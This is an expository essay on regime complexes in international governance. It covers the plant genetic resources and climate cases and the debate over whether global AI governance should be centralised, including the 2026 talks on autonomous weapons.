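# Regime complexes and the fragmented global governance of AI

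## What a regime complex is and how its rules change

A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international institutions that govern the same issue, with no agreed hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of who owns the genes of plants. Researchers have since applied it to climate change, forests, fisheries, trade and, from 2020, artificial intelligence. "Complex" here means a structure of connected parts, as in a housing complex. Orsini (2023) says in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance* that people often misread it as "complicated".

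Overlapping treaties give governments more ways to resist a rule they dislike. If only one treaty governs an issue, a government must contest the rule there or accept it. If several do, it can also take the matter to a more favorable body, or write a contrary rule elsewhere and wait for the two to conflict.

### From regimes to regime complexes

The older concept is the regime, which Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the expectations of states and other actors converge in some area of international relations. Principles, in his usage, are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific instructions and prohibitions. Decision-making procedures are the practices by which states make and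 carry out collective choices. A regime is therefore more than a one-off bargain, and parts of it may be unwritten. Krasner also held that states can change a regime's rules or procedures and keep the same regime, but that if they abandon its principles or norms, they end up with a different regime or none. This distinction helps with the plant case below.

Scholars disagreed from the start about whether regimes have any effect of their own. In the collection that Krasner's article introduced, the political economist Susan Strange argued that the term "regime" hides the underlying power and interests, and that a shift in either easily upsets the arrangements. Her doubt also applies to regime complexes, because the number of institutions hardly matters if strong states get the rules they want anyway.

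Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Each institution is an elemental regime, based on an explicit agreement and with its own norms, rules and procedures. Different participants make and maintain these agreements in separate forums, and a decision in one forum does not automatically apply in the others or clearly override their decisions. Most empirical studies had examined one regime at a time, usually a single treaty with its own organisation, but Raustiala and Victor thought this approach no longer suited a world with so many treaties.

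The lack of hierarchy is the most important part of this definition. Inside a country, a court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which of two conflicting rules prevails. International lawyers have maxims for these conflicts, such as preferring the later treaty to the earlier one, but Raustiala and Victor found them vague in application and often disputed. Claims to supremacy do not settle much either, because there are several and no agreement on which ranks highest. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) points out that under Article 103 of the UN Charter the Charter prevails over other treaties, while the EU's Court of Justice insists that European law and human rights obligations override conflicting international law.

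*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) places regime complexes on a continuum. A comprehensive regime, at one end, has fully integrated institutions and a single hierarchical set of rules for the whole issue. Full fragmentation, at the other end, means many institutions with no identifiable core and weak or no links between them. Two types fall in between: nested regimes, which have a core and a partial hierarchy, and regime complexes, whose parts are connected but have no overall architecture. How many links make a set of institutions a complex is a matter of judgement. Orsini recounts that Frank Biermann and colleagues preferred the term "fragmentation" because they thought it premature to identify real structures that the states themselves often did not know about.

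Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young tightened the definition in 2013. As Orsini restates it, a regime complex needs at least three regimes on a common subject, with overlapping membership and interactions that people recognise as potentially problematic, whether or not anyone manages them well. They dropped the requirement that no hierarchy exist among the regimes, calling it ambiguous and unnecessary. Alter and Raustiala restored it. In their view, the politics of a regime complex arise because nobody can say definitively whose rule prevails, and overlapping authority is enough to create that situation even before any institutions interact. Under their definition, two institutions can form a complex. The disagreement makes little difference for an old and crowded field, but it can determine whether a young one counts as a regime complex, since mandates there overlap on paper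 before they have clashed in practice.

### The case of plant genes

The plant case meets both tests. Plant genetic resources are the seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes that breeders and drug companies use. Raustiala and Victor divide them into raw resources, which are found in the wild, and worked resources, which people have improved. For example, a rainforest flower with an undiscovered gene against cancer is a raw resource, and a drug that a company develops from it is a worked one. For most of history anyone could take and use either kind, a principle later called "common heritage". By the end of the 1990s, governments treated raw resources as sovereign property, like oil or timber, and firms could hold patents or similar rights over worked ones. By Krasner's criterion this was a change of regime, because the norm itself had reversed.

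Raustiala and Victor explain the shift to property rights with the economist Harold Demsetz's idea that people press for such rights when a resource becomes more valuable. Genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered bacteria. Biotechnology firms then wanted similar protection abroad. Developing countries resisted at first but later came to see their forests as a source of income, encouraged by a 1991 deal in which the drug company Merck paid a Costa Rican institute for the right to prospect for useful genes. (Later studies suggest that governments had greatly overestimated what those genes were worth.) So the pressure for property rights came mostly from technology and money, while the institutions explain the uneven route the change took through five elemental regimes.

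| Elemental regime | Role in the case | Who dominated it |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV, the convention on new plant varieties (1961, amended in 1978 and 1991) | Rights for breeders over the varieties they create | Plant breeders |
| FAO, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization | Forum for a 1983 Undertaking and a later treaty on plant genetic resources | Agriculture ministries |
| CGIAR, a network of crop research centres | Gene banks, which store seed samples for breeders | No ministry named |
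| TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) (1994) | Minimum standards for patents and similar rights | Trade negotiators and intellectual property lawyers |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Conservation, and a share of the benefits for countries that supply genetic resources | Environment ministries |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. The same government could send an agriculture official to Rome, an environment official to the biodiversity talks and a trade official to Geneva, each with a separate agenda.

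### Four conjectures

Raustiala and Victor used the case to explore four conjectures about how rules develop under these conditions. They said they were not deriving a full theory, and they considered the plant case unusually intricate. A single case can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but not how common it is or what would have happened with one institution instead of five.

**In a regime complex, existing rules constrain new ones.** Older theory tended to assume that negotiators start with no rules in force. When trade negotiators took up plants in the late 1980s, breeders had already held rights under UPOV for decades, and developing countries had recorded their opposition at the FAO. No single rule could win consensus, but plants were too small an item to hold up the Uruguay Round, a huge trade negotiation. The resulting Article 27.3(b) of TRIPS requires countries to protect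 plant varieties through patents or an "effective *sui generis* system", meaning one made for the purpose. Some of the drafters had UPOV in mind, but other states would not endorse it, so the drafters left the wording vague. They also scheduled a review of how countries had interpreted the clause, originally for 1998, but it had barely begun by the end of 2003.

Raustiala and Victor contrast this with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Its negotiators also disagreed, but they faced no earlier rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, and they wrote precise limits with clear timetables. The comparison is suggestive but rather loose, because a minor item in a giant negotiation with a hard deadline may well be vague even where no earlier treaty exists. Raustiala and Victor observe that deadlines tended to produce broad language. They also found that history constrained the design of particular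 rules much more than the overall direction. The complex reversed its central norm within a few decades, even though its parts supposedly made one another hard to change.

In **forum shopping**, governments choose, leave or create institutions to get the rules they prefer. Developing countries took their case to the FAO, which was open to all states and where they were the dominant group. The United States, and to a lesser extent the EU, took intellectual property to the trade talks. Most developing countries thought the subject belonged at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. But they wanted access to rich countries' markets, and in the trade talks the United States could make stronger patent rules a condition of that access. Developing countries then sought in the Convention on Biological Diversity what they could not get in TRIPS, and secured language on a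 "fair and equitable" sharing of benefits. The United States strongly opposed that language, which contributed to its decision not to ratify the convention.

This episode is the case's best reply to Strange. The Convention and the WTO have broadly the same member states, but their rules on plant genes diverge. National power and interest alone do not easily explain why the same governments agreed to both sets of rules; it helps to know which ministry took part in each negotiation. Strange could answer that TRIPS forced changes in domestic law around the world and came with a strong system for settling disputes. The Convention and the FAO's declarations, by Raustiala and Victor's own account, had little effect at the time on how genetic resources moved. Every government could shop for a forum, but those with large markets to offer gained more from doing so.

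Orsini reviews several later environmental studies that contradict early theorists' expectation that regime complexes would reinforce the power of the already powerful. James Hollway and Johan Koskinen mapped fisheries agreements as a network and found the EU and Russia at the centre of the bilateral deals but small states at the centre of the multilateral ones. A central place in a network does not guarantee a state the rules it prefers, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seems. In a 2022 model by Daniel Verdier, weak actors gain more than strong ones from moving an issue to another regime. In forest governance, Orsini found that campaign groups were better than businesses at working across several institutions, provided they could afford to attend them all. Overall, the advantage of strong actors looks less automatic than the TRIPS case alone would suggest.

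Forum shopping can also mean creating a new institution. Germany and a few other states pushed for the International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009, because Germany thought the existing International Energy Agency was neglecting renewables.

**Inconsistency at the joints.** Diplomats who work with law want like cases treated alike, and they can usually achieve this within one agreement. Contradictions tend to accumulate at what Raustiala and Victor call the "joints" between elemental regimes, because no single negotiation covers them all. One defence is the savings clause, which states that a treaty leaves another agreement's rules intact. When governments negotiated the Biosafety Protocol in the late 1990s to regulate trade in genetically engineered goods, they spent much of the bargaining on a clause to preserve WTO rules against discriminatory trade barriers. Lawyers debated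 afterwards whether such clauses decide which rule applies.

Governments sometimes deliberately write a rule in one institution that conflicts with a rule in another, in order to force a change. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency. Their examples are the 1983 FAO Undertaking, with which developing countries tried to turn the agenda back to common heritage, and the Convention's provisions on intellectual property, which one could read as placing patents below environmental and development goals. Governments adopted the Convention in 1992 and TRIPS in 1994, so the target in the second example was a text still under negotiation. Intent is also hard to establish from wording alone, since a clause that contradicts another treaty may be deliberate or may simply have been written by a different ministry.

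**Rules through implementation.** According to the last conjecture, negotiators find it very hard to write detailed rules in advance when interests conflict and issues span several institutions. They instead adopt broad rules, see how these work in practice, and later change the formal text to match what worked. Domestic legislators do something similar, but they have courts to fill the gaps, and few international regimes have a court that could do this. The clearest example in the plant case is the long dispute over the gene banks.

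### From the 1983 Undertaking to the 2001 treaty

In November 1983 the FAO's member states adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources. Its first article, in FAO's *Resolution 8/83* (1983), calls plant genetic resources "a heritage of mankind" that should be "available without restriction". This covered plants improved by breeders as well as unimproved ones, which conflicted with the breeders' rights in UPOV. The Undertaking was not legally binding, but eight industrialised countries still entered formal reservations. They accepted open access to wild plants but were unwilling to give away commercial varieties.

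The first repair was to agree on an interpretation of the controversial articles. UPOV, the breeders' own institution, was asked to help draft it, although the text was directed against breeders' rights. The FAO Conference adopted the agreed interpretation in 1989, together with a second annex on farmers' rights, as the annexes to FAO's *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources* show. Farmers' rights are meant to recognise the contribution of farmers who have conserved and improved crops over generations. The compromise did not resolve the underlying conflict, but it allowed most of the reluctant countries to join, though the United States, Canada and Japan stayed out.

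It lasted two years. By 1991 developing countries had come to prefer owning their raw resources to sharing them, and a third annex made the heritage principle subject to state sovereignty. The annex's wording was almost identical to then-circulating drafts of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which followed in 1992 and gave states control over access to the genetic resources in their territory.

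That left the gene banks in an awkward position, because the CGIAR network had built its collections on common heritage and its centres gave samples to anyone who asked. Raustiala and Victor describe two solutions that the network tried first, both of which failed. One was to ignore the Convention, which infuriated developing countries that saw unpaid use of their plants as "biopiracy". The other was to split the collections by date, with open access to samples collected before 1992 and regulated access to later ones. This was expensive and went against researchers' habits. It also made little biological sense, because a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains, and it would have been nearly impossible to work out how much of its value came from a particular country's sample collected in a particular year.

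Meanwhile, governments had begun work on a legal solution. In November 1993 the FAO Conference decided to turn the Undertaking into a binding agreement in harmony with the Convention (European Commission, 2003). The negotiations took eight years, and in the final round delegates were still arguing over whether the new text would be subordinate to WTO rules. *A Global Instrument on Agrobiodiversity* (Mekouar, 2002) confirms that the FAO Conference adopted the treaty on 3 November 2001, which Raustiala and Victor mistakenly date to 2002. The vote was 116 to none, with Japan and the United States abstaining, according to a repost of FAO's *International Convention on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture* (2001). The treaty entered into force on 29 June 2004 (WIPO, *International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture*).

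The treaty gave breeders access to a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops, including gene bank collections. In exchange, according to a summary by the lawyer Laurence Helfer that Raustiala and Victor quote, those who commercialise products made with material from the pool pay a percentage of their profits into a fund for conservation, particularly by farmers and indigenous communities. For these crops, governments reversed the move to property and returned to something like common heritage, with payment for commercial use.

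Raustiala and Victor suggest that this order of events is typical of regime complexes, with states trying reinterpretation and practical adjustment first because these are easy, and writing new law only as a last resort. The TRIPS review, with its vague clause and years of delay, shows that the process can stall long before that last step. The treaty also had economic causes besides institutional conflict. Staple crops earn breeders little, so tracking the ownership of each sample would have cost more than it brought in, and governments might have chosen a common pool for that reason even under a single institution. But few of the environment officials who wrote the 1992 rules on sovereign access had to run a seed collection. Gene banks spent a decade trying to do so under those rules, which gave the negotiators in Rome a much better idea of what the rules would cost.

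## Why climate governance has many institutions, and how to judge them

In their study of plant genes, Raustiala and Victor explain how rules change once several institutions overlap. Keohane and Victor used the case of climate change to ask why governments build several institutions in the first place, and whether a single one would serve them better. The discussion below is based on the full draft they presented in early 2010, rather than the article they published in 2011. The draft gives functional, strategic and organisational reasons why governments build several institutions. In the published abstract, Keohane and Victor call the strategic reasons "interest-based" and list them first.

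### The institutions around 2010

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which nearly every state had joined, was the most visible institution. Its 1997 Kyoto Protocol was meant to grow into a comprehensive regime. But the Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it, so Keohane and Victor judged its practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic".

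Several governments also worked in clubs, small groups that choose their members. George W. Bush's administration set up a six-country partnership on low-carbon technology, which included China and India. It then found this club too small and in 2007 convened sixteen states in what later became the Major Economies Forum. The G20, which finance ministers had started after the Asian financial crisis, agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. The World Bank ran several climate funds, and its fund against deforestation moved ahead while UN talks on deforestation stalled. Countries also made bilateral deals, including one that gave India access to nuclear material and technology. Keohane and Victor expected that deal to keep India's emissions far below their likely path.

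Governments had built some of these institutions for other purposes. The Montreal Protocol was designed to protect the ozone layer, but according to some studies it did much more than the Kyoto Protocol to limit warming gases. Which institutions belong to "the climate complex" therefore depends on how broadly one defines the issue. Keohane and Victor included institutions that affect the climate as well as those with a climate mandate, and this broad definition makes it easier to find a regime complex.

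### Why no single institution took over

The functional argument is that "climate change" covers several problems, and that these need different kinds of cooperation.

| Problem | Example | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a common resource | Limiting emissions | Countries that keep emitting still benefit from the cuts that others make |
| Supplying a public good | Scientific assessment, research on clean technology | Useful knowledge spreads to countries that did not pay for it |
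| Compensating reluctant parties | Funding cleaner investment in poorer countries | Some governments refuse limits unless others bear the cost |
| Preventing a public bad | Reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth | One or a few states could act alone, so the others must find a way to restrain them |

Even limiting emissions has several possible solutions, which call for different members and different rules. Keohane and Victor point to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which worked because states could keep offending ships out of major ports. Similarly, rich countries could open their carbon markets only to countries with strict limits. The treaty on North Pacific fur seals worked because its few members could watch one another and retaliate against cheats. Black carbon, or soot, harms local health as well as the climate, so a government has reason to cut it whatever its neighbours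 do.

In their strategic argument, Keohane and Victor expect a comprehensive regime when nearly all of the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad issue. On climate, the powerful states wanted different things, and those with similar interests formed clubs whose benefits they could largely keep to themselves. But the leading states also needed links between issues, so complete fragmentation did not suit them. A government that wants deep emission cuts has to compensate reluctant competitors, and private carbon markets can raise much more money for this than transfers between governments. Emission limits create those markets, so the government has an interest in tying compensation to limits. The result is separate institutions with links between them.

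The organisational argument is that countries became serious about the climate at different times, and the early movers built partial institutions that suited them. The EU invested heavily in binding targets, timetables and emissions trading, then fitted its domestic policies to that approach. Changing course would have been expensive, so it had good reason to keep arrangements that worked passably well. Other countries found it easier to build something alongside these arrangements than to reopen the whole negotiation. The compromise at the 2009 Copenhagen conference allowed this by letting some countries continue under Kyoto's legal framework while others, notably the United States, took a different approach.

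The functional argument is probably the weakest. Trade also covers very different problems, from tariffs to plant patents, but governments put most of them into one organisation. Keohane and Victor attribute this to the large private benefits of membership, which members readily extended to one another. So the incentives of powerful states seem to matter more than the variety of problems, although variety gives states more to disagree about.

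### The feasible alternative

Keohane and Victor concede that a comprehensive regime would probably be better than a regime complex if it were legitimate, adaptive and effective, but they do not think governments would agree to one. They argue that a real regime complex should instead be compared with a politically feasible comprehensive regime, which would look rather like the Kyoto Protocol.

Their main evidence against such a regime is Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. Investors could earn credits by funding projects that lowered emissions in developing countries, and rich countries could count these credits towards their own targets. A credit is genuine only if the reduction would not have happened anyway, which is hard to verify. Studies, including one Victor co-wrote, suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real reductions. Reform proved very difficult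 within the UN process, where there was strong pressure to issue more credits rather than improve their quality.

Keohane and Victor blame institutional monopoly. With one body in charge, nobody could easily offer a stricter standard, and developing countries denounced attempts to work in small groups outside it. They also cite Kazakhstan, which had tried for over a decade to join the countries with Kyoto targets so that it could take part in carbon markets. The procedures kept it out, although its entry would have served the Protocol's purpose.

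The bad credits show that a monopoly can fail, but not that competition would have done better. The buyer and the seller of a credit both gain when it overstates the reduction, so rival standards might well attract users by being lax. Keohane and Victor propose that leading governments set tighter rules than the Mechanism's and make buyers liable for the quality of the credits they buy. Using a formal model, which he compares with evidence from development finance and election monitoring, the political scientist Tyler Pratt (2019) finds more generally that a regime complex can increase policy change if institutions with more demanding rules also provide more value to states. To meet this condition, a strict carbon market would have to be worth more to its members than a lax one, for instance because its credits sell at a higher price.

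Keohane and Victor claim two advantages for regime complexes. The first is flexibility across issues, since different groups of states can accept different obligations. For example, a group of countries with carbon markets could tax imports from countries without comparable limits, but developing countries would veto such a tax in any universal negotiation. The second is adaptability over time, since countries can move at different speeds, and when nobody knows the best approach, governments can try several and keep what works. The Convention was much harder to adapt. Adopting formal voting procedures required unanimous consent, which the oil exporters refused for years.

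They also concede several dangers. Institutions may conflict and produce gridlock. The lack of hierarchy can create more veto points, where one party can block a decision. Forum shopping could in principle cause a race to the bottom, in which institutions weaken their rules to attract members.

The principle of comparing feasible options is sound, but Keohane and Victor do not apply it evenly. They use Kyoto as their example of a failing comprehensive regime, and the institutions around it as their example of a regime complex that performs badly. Most of the advantages they describe belong to a better regime complex that governments had not yet built, and its feasibility also needs to be examined. Feasibility can also change. Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, although governments achieved that breadth by accepting weaker commitments. The agreement fits Keohane and Victor's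 advice to keep the Convention as an umbrella for many separate efforts, but they could not agree on the merits of "pledge and review", in which each country proposes its own actions.

### Six criteria

A regime complex does not gain these advantages automatically, so Keohane and Victor propose six criteria for judging one. In their summary for a Harvard climate project, they rank the existing climate complex low on all six. Their reasons, given in the draft, concern the years from 1997 to 2008, when the Kyoto Protocol dominated.

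| Criterion | Meaning | Main problem under Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Some countries had binding limits while their economic competitors had none |
| Accountability | Others can hold an actor to a standard and sanction it for failing | Many states had no binding obligation to answer for |
| Effectiveness | The rules are appropriate and compliance is reasonable | No credible mechanism to secure compliance |
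| Determinacy | Anyone can readily find out what the rules require | No mandatory procedure for settling disputes |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would destroy or fundamentally alter the arrangement | The United States was dissatisfied, and other rich countries might follow |
| Epistemic quality | The rules fit the science, managers are accountable, and both the rules and the terms of accountability can change | The rules had a modest effect on world emissions and were hard to change |

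The criteria are qualitative, without scores or weights, and they can conflict. A company that builds a power station wants rules that will last for decades, which favours determinacy and sustainability, but adaptability, the supposed strength of a regime complex, requires rules that can change. Effectiveness differs from the other criteria because it is partly the result that they should produce. The list is therefore better for finding faults in a particular arrangement than for ranking arrangements.

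### The climate record since 2011

Keohane and Victor grew more cautious as they revised the article. In July 2010 they described the narrower climate institutions as "already thriving". In the 2011 abstract they wrote only that "experiments abound", and added that there is "little reason for optimism" about cutting emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

So far they have been right. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest assessment on 21 October 2026. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). To keep warming below two degrees, emissions would have to fall 24% from that level by 2035, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Countries' new pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%, even if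 fully implemented. Projected warming by 2100 is 2.6 degrees if countries keep their latest pledges and 2.8 degrees under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.

There has been some progress. Emissions growth slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, Carbon Brief reports. Projections of future warming stood at 3 to 3.5 degrees when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to UNEP text in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP also finds that climate policies have had real effects, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted.

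It is hard to say how much of this the regime complex achieved. Keohane and Victor hoped that cheap technology would make most of the climate problem easier, and they recommended a club of leading innovators because six countries accounted for about 85% of the world's research and development spending. Clean technology did advance, but national policies and commercial competition may have produced much of that progress without such a club. The missed target also does not show that a comprehensive regime would have done better. The world had a near-universal convention throughout this period, and we cannot know what a stricter one would have done.

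### Power and deference

Henning and Pratt (2023) observe in *Hierarchy and differentiation in international regime complexes* that scholars still disagree about whether regime complexity helps or harms governance. Part of the dispute is about power. Following many negotiations takes diplomats and lawyers, and a large state can create a new forum when it dislikes an old one, as the Bush administration did twice on climate. *Competition and regime complex architecture*, a study of international education, describes powerful states using competition between institutions to shift the status quo. Keohane and Victor count it as an advantage that a regime complex would allow import taxes despite opposition from developing countries, but those countries would lose a veto.

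In the fisheries and forest studies that Orsini reviews, small states and campaign groups did better than early theorists expected, which is evidence against the view that regime complexes favour powerful states. A universal body doesn't reliably protect weak states either, because its vetoes protect whoever likes the existing rules. On climate, that included the oil exporters but not Kazakhstan. A regime complex seems to favour powerful states most when they can act without the others' consent and have something valuable to offer those who follow.

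Scholars also disagree about whether a regime complex stays without hierarchy. Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, used policy documents on counterterrorism, election monitoring and intellectual property to study deference, in which one international organisation accepts another's exercise of authority, for example by adopting its rules. Organisations that deferred to one another were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of an issue, which reduces conflict between their rules. But organisations with weaker members also tended to defer to those with more powerful members. Deference can therefore produce a useful division of labour and still reflect power. These findings are statistical associations, and an organisation may cite another's rules in a document without changing what its members do.

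It is less clear whether such rankings grow stronger over time. Elsig, Kim and colleagues find that regime complexes become more hierarchical as the links between institutions intensify, while the education study finds that competition erodes the dominance of established institutions. Both can be true, because new institutions can enter some fields much more easily than others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter (2022) propose a framework that allows the structure of a complex to vary, so researchers can compare fields instead of assuming that all of them lack hierarchy. An informal ranking is still weaker than a legal one, because an organisation that defers to another can stop doing so.

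## Whether AI needs one central institution

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. During those talks, Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked at how centralised and fragmented institutions had fared in other fields, mainly trade and the environment, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Their journal article *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020) applied the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

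Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, and environmental policy much less so. They are only partly convinced by the objection that AI is too varied for one institution because a medical tool and an autonomous weapon carry very different risks. Governments, they point out, run environment ministries without having settled exactly what counts as the environment. A central body could also take on a few related issues, such as military uses, or regulate the computing hardware that developers need. The paper compares the advantages and disadvantages of centralisation in the abstract, without choosing between these designs.

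### What a central body could offer

The first of their six considerations is political power. A body that holds most of the authority on an issue should have more influence over states and other organisations. Their main example is the WTO, whose members apply common rules such as equal treatment of all other members. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures in their own treaties for fear of conflicting with these rules, which scholars call a chilling effect. Environmental policy has no body with comparable authority. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that destroy ozone, although these are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not address this problem until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which Cihon and colleagues date to 2015.

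The chilling effect shows that the WTO is powerful, but it isn't an effect worth repeating, because it deprived environmental negotiators of a useful tool. A strong AI body with a mandate to promote the technology could similarly discourage labour or privacy rules elsewhere. Governments eventually fixed the hydrofluorocarbon problem under the Montreal Protocol, without a central environmental authority, though it took them almost thirty years.

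The case for a single institution is more straightforward on efficiency and participation. Governments have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, reports and staff, and lawyers call the result "treaty congestion". Poorer states and campaign groups cannot attend all the meetings. Cihon and colleagues already saw this in AI in 2020, with simultaneous meetings around the world and several organisations each needing their own machine learning experts. A single body would be easier to follow, but also easier to lobby, which helps companies as well as campaigners.

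### Slow, brittle or shallow

Central institutions take a long time to set up. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38%. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be particularly slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments do. Meanwhile, developers and leading states could establish their own practices as the norm.

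The tariff comparison exaggerates how much the number of parties prolongs negotiations. The Uruguay Round also dealt with patents and created the WTO, so the number of parties alone does not explain its length.

A central body can also be brittle, meaning easy to capture or unable to adapt. Critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A flagship AI institution that failed publicly could discredit better proposals that came later, and one that survived but achieved little could block them, much as Keohane and Victor thought the Kyoto process had done with carbon credits. But powerful actors can capture a regime complex too, because they can afford to send people to every forum. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends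 far more on design than on centralisation. Governments can reduce it, for example, by scheduling regular renegotiations or writing sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless it is renewed.

The trade-off between breadth and depth is harder to avoid through design. An agreement can rarely have both many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement expected opposition in the US Senate, so they included few legal obligations, which allowed the president to accept the agreement without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway, and the other parties kept the weaker rules. If there are several institutions, a reluctant power can at least join some of them. One proposal for military AI would create separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, in the hope that powerful states would ratify one or two.

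Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off affects every treaty, and small groups do not automatically escape it. They cite the Bush administration's low-carbon partnership as a club that some scholars think helped climate policy, but its commitments were non-binding. The trade-off matters more for a central body, however, because its supposed advantage is combining strict rules with wide membership.

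### Coordination and forum shopping

The remaining two considerations could favour either side. A central body makes it easier to avoid conflicting mandates, but separate institutions can also coordinate from below, as when the parties to the UN climate convention asked other organisations to reduce emissions within their own fields. Separate institutions sometimes merge, as when a general trade agreement and many regional and sectoral ones came together in the WTO, though this took decades. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, which has many centres of decision-making, expect the same benefits from experimentation as Keohane and Victor do.

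Cihon and colleagues were unsure whether AI institutions would organise themselves in this way. Rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so they are hard to develop separately. A few states also control most of the computing power and expertise, which lets them choose among forums.

This leads to forum shopping. In the dispute over intellectual property, rich countries resisted attempts to handle the subject in the UN's trade and development conference, then took it to the WTO. The United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind. Companies can be selective too. Leading AI firms sent representatives to an OECD expert group but seemed to give the UN's Internet Governance Forum lower priority. Weaker states and campaigners can also use the tactic, and autonomous weapons are the example Cihon and colleagues discuss most.

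### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. By 2019, frustrated campaigners were threatening to leave. Campaign groups and some states had earlier taken landmines out of the Convention and produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Cihon and colleagues thought a similar move could speed things up, but might also encourage more forum shopping and lead to weak agreements that nobody implements.

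In October 2026 supporters of a treaty were still trying to get one inside the Convention. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

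The Convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia weakened the proposal over the week, and the majority made concessions to keep them on board. By two in the morning on Saturday, the draft had replaced the promise of a treaty with a promise to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

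Nations at UN talks on AI weapons agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the decision a "significant achievement". Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, concluded that serious states would now have to go elsewhere.

The threat to leave seems to have had little effect on Russia. It should work best on governments that would rather help write a treaty than see others write it without them. Russia and the United States can stay out, as both did with the Ottawa Treaty. Supporters of a ban therefore have to choose between strict rules without some of the main developers of these weapons and weak rules with them. A central AI agency would have had the same problem if it also decided by consensus. At the UN, where resolutions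 need only a majority, 163 countries could pass one without Russia's agreement, but it does not bind Russia.

### Monitor before deciding

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because states would be stuck with it. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and recommended monitoring whether the existing institutions were coping, for which they proposed three questions.

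| Theme | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How far do the principles and rules of different bodies contradict one another? | Opposing rules or goals |
| Coordination | Are the bodies taking steps to complement one another? | Liaison arrangements, joint projects, rules that reinforce one another |
| Catalyst | Is the regime complex organising itself to fill gaps? | New rules on problems that international law does not clearly cover, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare |

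Researchers could answer these questions by surveying experts, mapping which bodies cite one another, and using software to check official texts for contradictions. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board, which coordinates UN agencies, could then review the results regularly. However, both organisations have an interest in the answer. The questions also lack thresholds, so two observers could agree on how much conflict exists and still disagree about whether it justifies a central body.

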